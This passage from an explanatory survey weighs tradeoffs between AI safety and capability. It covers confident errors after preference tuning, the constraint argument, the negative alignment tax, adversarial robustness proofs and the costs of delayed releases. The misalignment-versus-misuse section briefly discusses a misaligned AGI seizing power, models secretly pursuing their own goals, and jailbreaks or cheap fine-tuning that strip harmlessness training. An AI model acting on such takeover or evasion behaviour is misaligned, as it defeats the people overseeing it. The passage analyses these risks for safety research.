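|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 4% | 5,499 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 3% | 6,908 | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 3% | 5,592 | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 3% | 5,326 | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 4% | 8,788 | 23% |

Part of the change is a shift in the confidence scale, because the tuned models gave high confidence to about two to four times as many answers. A developer could correct for that with a higher cut-off. The exact numbers are uncertain, because one of the paper's tables shows Mistral-7B becoming less accurate after tuning, while another shows it becoming more accurate on both datasets. Both tables show a sharp rise in confident errors.

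To see whether abstention could still help, the researchers took the answers with at least 95% confidence and discarded the least certain 20% of them. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. An ideal ranking would have discarded only wrong answers and raised accuracy to about 93% and 92%.

These small gains come from using confidence to sort answers that the same signal had already rated as nearly certain. Across all questions, confidence was still informative for the tuned Mistral-7B. By the published counts, it answered 42% of all questions correctly, but 75% of those on which it was at least 95% confident.

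The same caution applies to semantic entropy. Huang, Li and colleagues report that its AUROC fell from 0.78 in pretrained models to 0.51 in tuned ones, little better than chance. Phillips and colleagues got at least 0.75 with tuned models on TriviaQA. The results probably differ because Huang, Li and colleagues concentrated on confident errors, where repeated sampling often produced the same false answer.

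Much of the limit seems to come from the training method and from relying on a model's output probabilities, because the model's internal layers still contain some of the missing information. In a version of Mistral-7B with extra preference training, a probe of the middle and late layers separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80. In the ordinary tuned model, the best signal from the output reached 0.69. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that a model can contain evidence of its mistakes that its output probabilities don't show.

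Standard preference training keeps rewarding a model for widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, however wide it already is. The researchers capped this reward, with a lower cap where the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, and its accuracy was 47.6% with the cap and 43.8% without it. The capped version did better on both measures, so this is avoidable interference.

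But the model had made 1,615 confident errors before this extra training, so the cap mostly kept the training from adding more. After a single pass, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4%. No experiment has yet restored a tuned model to the low rate of confident errors seen after pretraining while keeping the benefits of tuning.

Some of the limit may still be inherent in the problem. Even at an AUROC of 0.80, a wrong answer outranks a right one in a fifth of pairs, and nobody knows how many of those pairs a better probe could rank correctly. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may represent it the same way it represents a fact. In that case, only an outside source could reveal the error.

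## Arguments that some tradeoff must remain

Experiments on refusal, sycophancy and hallucination can only test the methods researchers have tried. Some researchers have therefore looked for general arguments that safety must involve some tradeoff whatever the method, and others have argued in response that it need not.

### The constraint argument

Suppose a system can choose from a set of options A, and safety rules limit it to a smaller set S within A. For any goal f,

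max of f over S ≤ max of f over A,

because every option in S is also in A. Safety rules therefore can't raise the highest possible score on a goal that ignores safety. They leave it unchanged if the best option happens to be safe, and otherwise they lower it.

We can infer little from the inequality about a system far from its maximum. Suppose an AI agent has five possible plans for raising a company's sales. Two are safe and would earn 90 and 80. Three are unsafe and would earn 100, 20 and 10. Banning the unsafe plans lowers the maximum from 100 to 90. But a weak agent that picks a plan at random earns an average of 60 with all five plans and 85 with only the safe ones. A more capable agent tests several plans and uses the best one.

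| Plans the agent can test | Average earnings, all plans allowed | Average earnings, safe plans only |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60 | 85 |
| 2 | 85 | 90 |
| 3 | 95 | 90 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 |

The ban helps an agent that can test one or two plans and hurts an agent that can test three or more. The benefit depends on the safe plans being better on average, which won't always be true. The loss is certain in this example because only an unsafe plan earns more than 90. As systems approach the performance of the best safe option, any further gain has to come from unsafe ones.

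The inequality doesn't show how large the loss is or how close today's systems are to the limit. The loss also depends on what the goal leaves out. If the unsafe plan that earns 100 also brought an average of 15 in fines, it would be worth 85 to the company, and the ban would cost nothing.

### Unsafe rivals and safety dials

Some AI safety researchers make the stronger claim that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, another agent could achieve more of it unsafely. On this view the best option is almost never safe, whereas the inequality allows it to be. The claim is a conjecture. Its supporters expect that someone could define "safe" and "almost any" precisely enough to prove it, but they have not done so themselves.

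The claim that some tradeoff must remain is most plausible for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, because more resources and fewer scruples would nearly always help. It is less plausible for goals with a ceiling. If a safe agent can prove a theorem, an unsafe one can't improve on that result, although it might finish sooner. The claim may also matter little for weak systems, because almost every agent below some level of ability may be safe enough. One guess is that this level is not far above an average human's.

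A more practical argument is that developers have to trade safety against capability when they build and run AI systems. They have to decide how long to test a system before release and how often people must approve its plans. They also decide how much money, computing power and internet access to give it, and how cautiously it should interpret laws and social norms. Each decision has a range of options, from those that make the system safer but less capable to those that make it more capable but riskier.

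Early testing makes a system both safer and more useful, because developers also learn how to improve the product. Suppose that a system's usefulness after t weeks of testing is 100 − (t − 4)². A developer who tests for two weeks reaches 96 and would gain both safety and usefulness from two more. After the fourth week, developers face a tradeoff, because further testing makes the system safer but less useful. The fifth week lowers usefulness by only 1 point, but testing for eight weeks lowers it by 16 points from its peak.

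A few examples can't prove that every approach to safety involves a tradeoff. The argument is hard to reject for testing, though, because a developer could avoid choosing between more testing and an earlier release only if further tests would reveal nothing worth knowing. That seems unlikely for a new and powerful system. But the tradeoff can become much smaller. If automated tests find in a day what used to take a week, the same testing delays release by much less.

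Researchers who think some tradeoff between safety and capability is inevitable use that view to defend imperfect safety proposals. If every proposal involves a tradeoff, that alone is no reason to reject one, and proposals should be judged by how much capability they give up. These researchers would still reject a proposal if the safe system could never do what an unsafe one can, even with more time and money, and was also too weak to help with safety research.

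Critics reply that cost isn't the only consideration, because governments can enforce a safety rule only if outsiders can check whether a company follows it. An expensive safety measure that inspectors can check may therefore protect people better than a cheap one they can't. Cost still matters, because companies will try harder to evade an expensive rule.

### Can safety make AI more capable?

Other researchers argue that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning an alignment technique can make a system more capable. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies widely adopted because it made chat models more useful as well as less harmful. In Anthropic's early experiments, it also improved larger models' scores on some tests. Advocates hope to find techniques that improve capabilities so much that even a company with no interest in safety would have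 to use them to stay competitive.

A negative tax is compatible with the constraint argument because the two use different baselines. Training on human feedback makes a model more useful than it was after pretraining. But developers could use the same method to reward only helpfulness, and the resulting model might be even more useful to someone who doesn't care about harm. The tax would then be positive relative to the most useful model the method could produce, even though it is negative relative to the pretrained model.

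Critics also object that a technique can help with both goals without making safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. Suppose developers need 100 months of work to build a powerful but dangerous system and 150 months to build a safe one. The table shows how three techniques could change these times.

| Technique | Work needed for dangerous AI | Work needed for safe AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 150 |
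| Speeds up both equally | 70 | 120 |
| Speeds up safe AI more | 70 | 90 |
| Works only in safe AI | 100 | 80 |

All three techniques have a negative tax in the sense that they make safe AI easier to build. But the one that speeds up safe and dangerous AI equally brings dangerous AI 30 months closer and leaves safe AI 50 months behind it. Only the technique that works solely in safe AI would make safe AI arrive first.

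Advocates accept much of this. They say they are interested in techniques whose safety is what adds the capability, so that a developer can't have one without the other. One idea is to build AI that takes others' interests into account in all its decisions, which might also make it better at cooperating. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a powerful system. Training on human feedback doesn't qualify, because a developer can use it to instil almost any behaviour that raters prefer.

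### Misalignment against misuse

Another argument for a lasting tradeoff centres on that flexibility. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. A misaligned AGI, which pursues goals its designers did not intend, might take control from humanity, since power is useful for almost any goal. If an AGI reliably does what its operators want, they could use it to dominate everyone else. Better alignment would then reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by people.

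Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this conflict follows from what alignment means. An AI aligned with one group may harm people outside it, but nobody is left out if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally. Partial alignment might also prevent a takeover without making the system reliable enough to carry out a long criminal plan. Or a system might still be prone to attempt a takeover but be obedient enough to be used for a single catastrophic act.

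An AI system could have goals that match people's current goals, or it could keep adjusting its goals as people's goals change. The first kind is harder to misuse, because an operator who later turns malicious can't simply redirect it. But its goals may come to differ from what people want, which brings back the risk of misalignment. Developers could also give AI goals with a natural end, such as having fun tonight, which provide less reason to accumulate power than an open-ended goal such as maximizing pleasure.

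Some who argue that a tradeoff must remain see less promise in existing methods. Training on feedback makes models more helpful and honest, which also makes them more useful to criminals. Harmlessness training counters this, but users get around it with jailbreaks, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove it cheaply. Steering a model's activations gives its designers even finer control, whatever their aims. Many safety researchers also want AI systems to accept correction, but a system that accepts every correction will accept a malicious one.

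They consider robustness a possible exception. A robust model keeps behaving the same way on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, so it resists jailbreaks without giving anyone new control over its goals. But if its goals were already bad, robustness would make them harder to correct.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they examine only a few techniques. Their main argument is that catastrophic misuse would be very hard without any alignment. This applies less to further improvements in models that already follow instructions well. For example, preventing a model from secretly pursuing its own goals might greatly reduce the risk of a takeover while giving criminals little they don't already have.

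Checking who is asking can help with dual-use requests, but it doesn't protect against designers who are themselves the danger. The paper therefore treats social measures that could reduce both risks as more promising. These include easing the race between companies, requiring independent risk assessments before release and making companies liable for harm. Some policies still involve a tradeoff. Publishing a powerful model's weights gives more people the chance to misuse it, but also prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

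### What image classifiers suggest about proofs

Researchers have spent years studying the mathematics of one apparent tradeoff between safety and performance. Tiny, often invisible changes to an image can make a classifier confidently wrong. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by training the classifier on altered images, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered ones.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that robustness must reduce accuracy on a data distribution they constructed. Each case belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, for example 10,000, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 in class +1 or −0.03 in class −1. A single weak feature is almost useless,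 but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 turns 0.03 into −0.03, so a classifier that uses the weak features is then almost always wrong. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

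Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered cases has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ · p / (1 − p),

where p is how often the strong feature is right. At p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier that is 96% accurate on unaltered cases can therefore be at most 76% accurate under attack, and one that is 99% accurate at most 19%.

No amount of training data can remove this limit, because the attack makes typical cases from one class look the same as some unaltered cases from the other. After an attack, a typical case from class +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. So does an unaltered case from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Cases with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the unaltered data, so a classifier with only 1% errors can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore answers +1 for at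 most a fifth of the attacked cases that look the same.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes that this is a fair test. In a version with one strong and one weak feature, an attack can leave both features pointing to the other class. By the paper's definition, the result isn't a proper adversarial example. A classifier that changes its answer could be responding correctly to the new evidence.

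It is also unclear whether real images overlap in this way. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the smallest distance between training images from different classes in four datasets. They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratios are new calculations.

| Dataset | Usual size of an attack | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
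|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. A perfect classifier exists if the ratio is more than 2. If an attack can move an image by at most r and the classes are more than 2r apart, the image always stays closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that chose the nearest class would be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff in image classification comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

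The result relies on measurements of the images in the datasets, and a larger sample might include pairs from different classes that look more alike. The proof also assumes that the classifier is given the location of every class, and it doesn't show how to learn those locations from a limited number of examples.

Yang and colleagues still found a large tradeoff in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while a robust training method called TRADES gave 84.5% and 48.6%. But part of the loss was avoidable. On images of house numbers, they combined another robust method with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.2% on unaltered images and from 51.4% to 55.2% under attack. Tsipras and colleagues had also found that adversarial training can improve accuracy on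 unaltered images when training data are scarce.

The gap has narrowed since then but hasn't closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary ones. Across four tests, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. A robust model beat its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, each time by about 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the same one, but the same-architecture comparisons gave a similar range, from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

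Even so, the frontier has moved a long way. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison was 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.3% accurate under attack, far above the figures for TRADES in 2020, although the attacks differed. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes extra unlabelled data as one way researchers have pushed the frontier outward. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still calls the tradeoff an inherent flaw of adversarial training, but it cites theoretical work that casts doubt on this, and it aims to improve both kinds of accuracy at once.

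A proof of a tradeoff is therefore relevant only where its assumptions hold. The overlap between classes that Tsipras and colleagues assumed seems to be missing from common image datasets, yet the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy has persisted in practice despite years of work. Dual-use requests are almost the opposite case, because defenders and attackers can send identical requests.

### Time as a cost of safety

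Even a safety measure that doesn't make the finished model worse can delay it. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

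Delay also harms the public by postponing AI's benefits. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But he also expects AI to help cure most major diseases, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make its next model safer, since slowing the field was not the company's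 main stated purpose.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects doing this throughout the period of rapid automation to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other.

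How much a delay hurts a company depends on what its rivals do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Some companies do stop alone, as OpenAI did when it paused training after a security breach. But in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warn that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development across the field. If every company slowed down equally, none would fall behind, but patients would still wait longer for any cure that AI helps to find.
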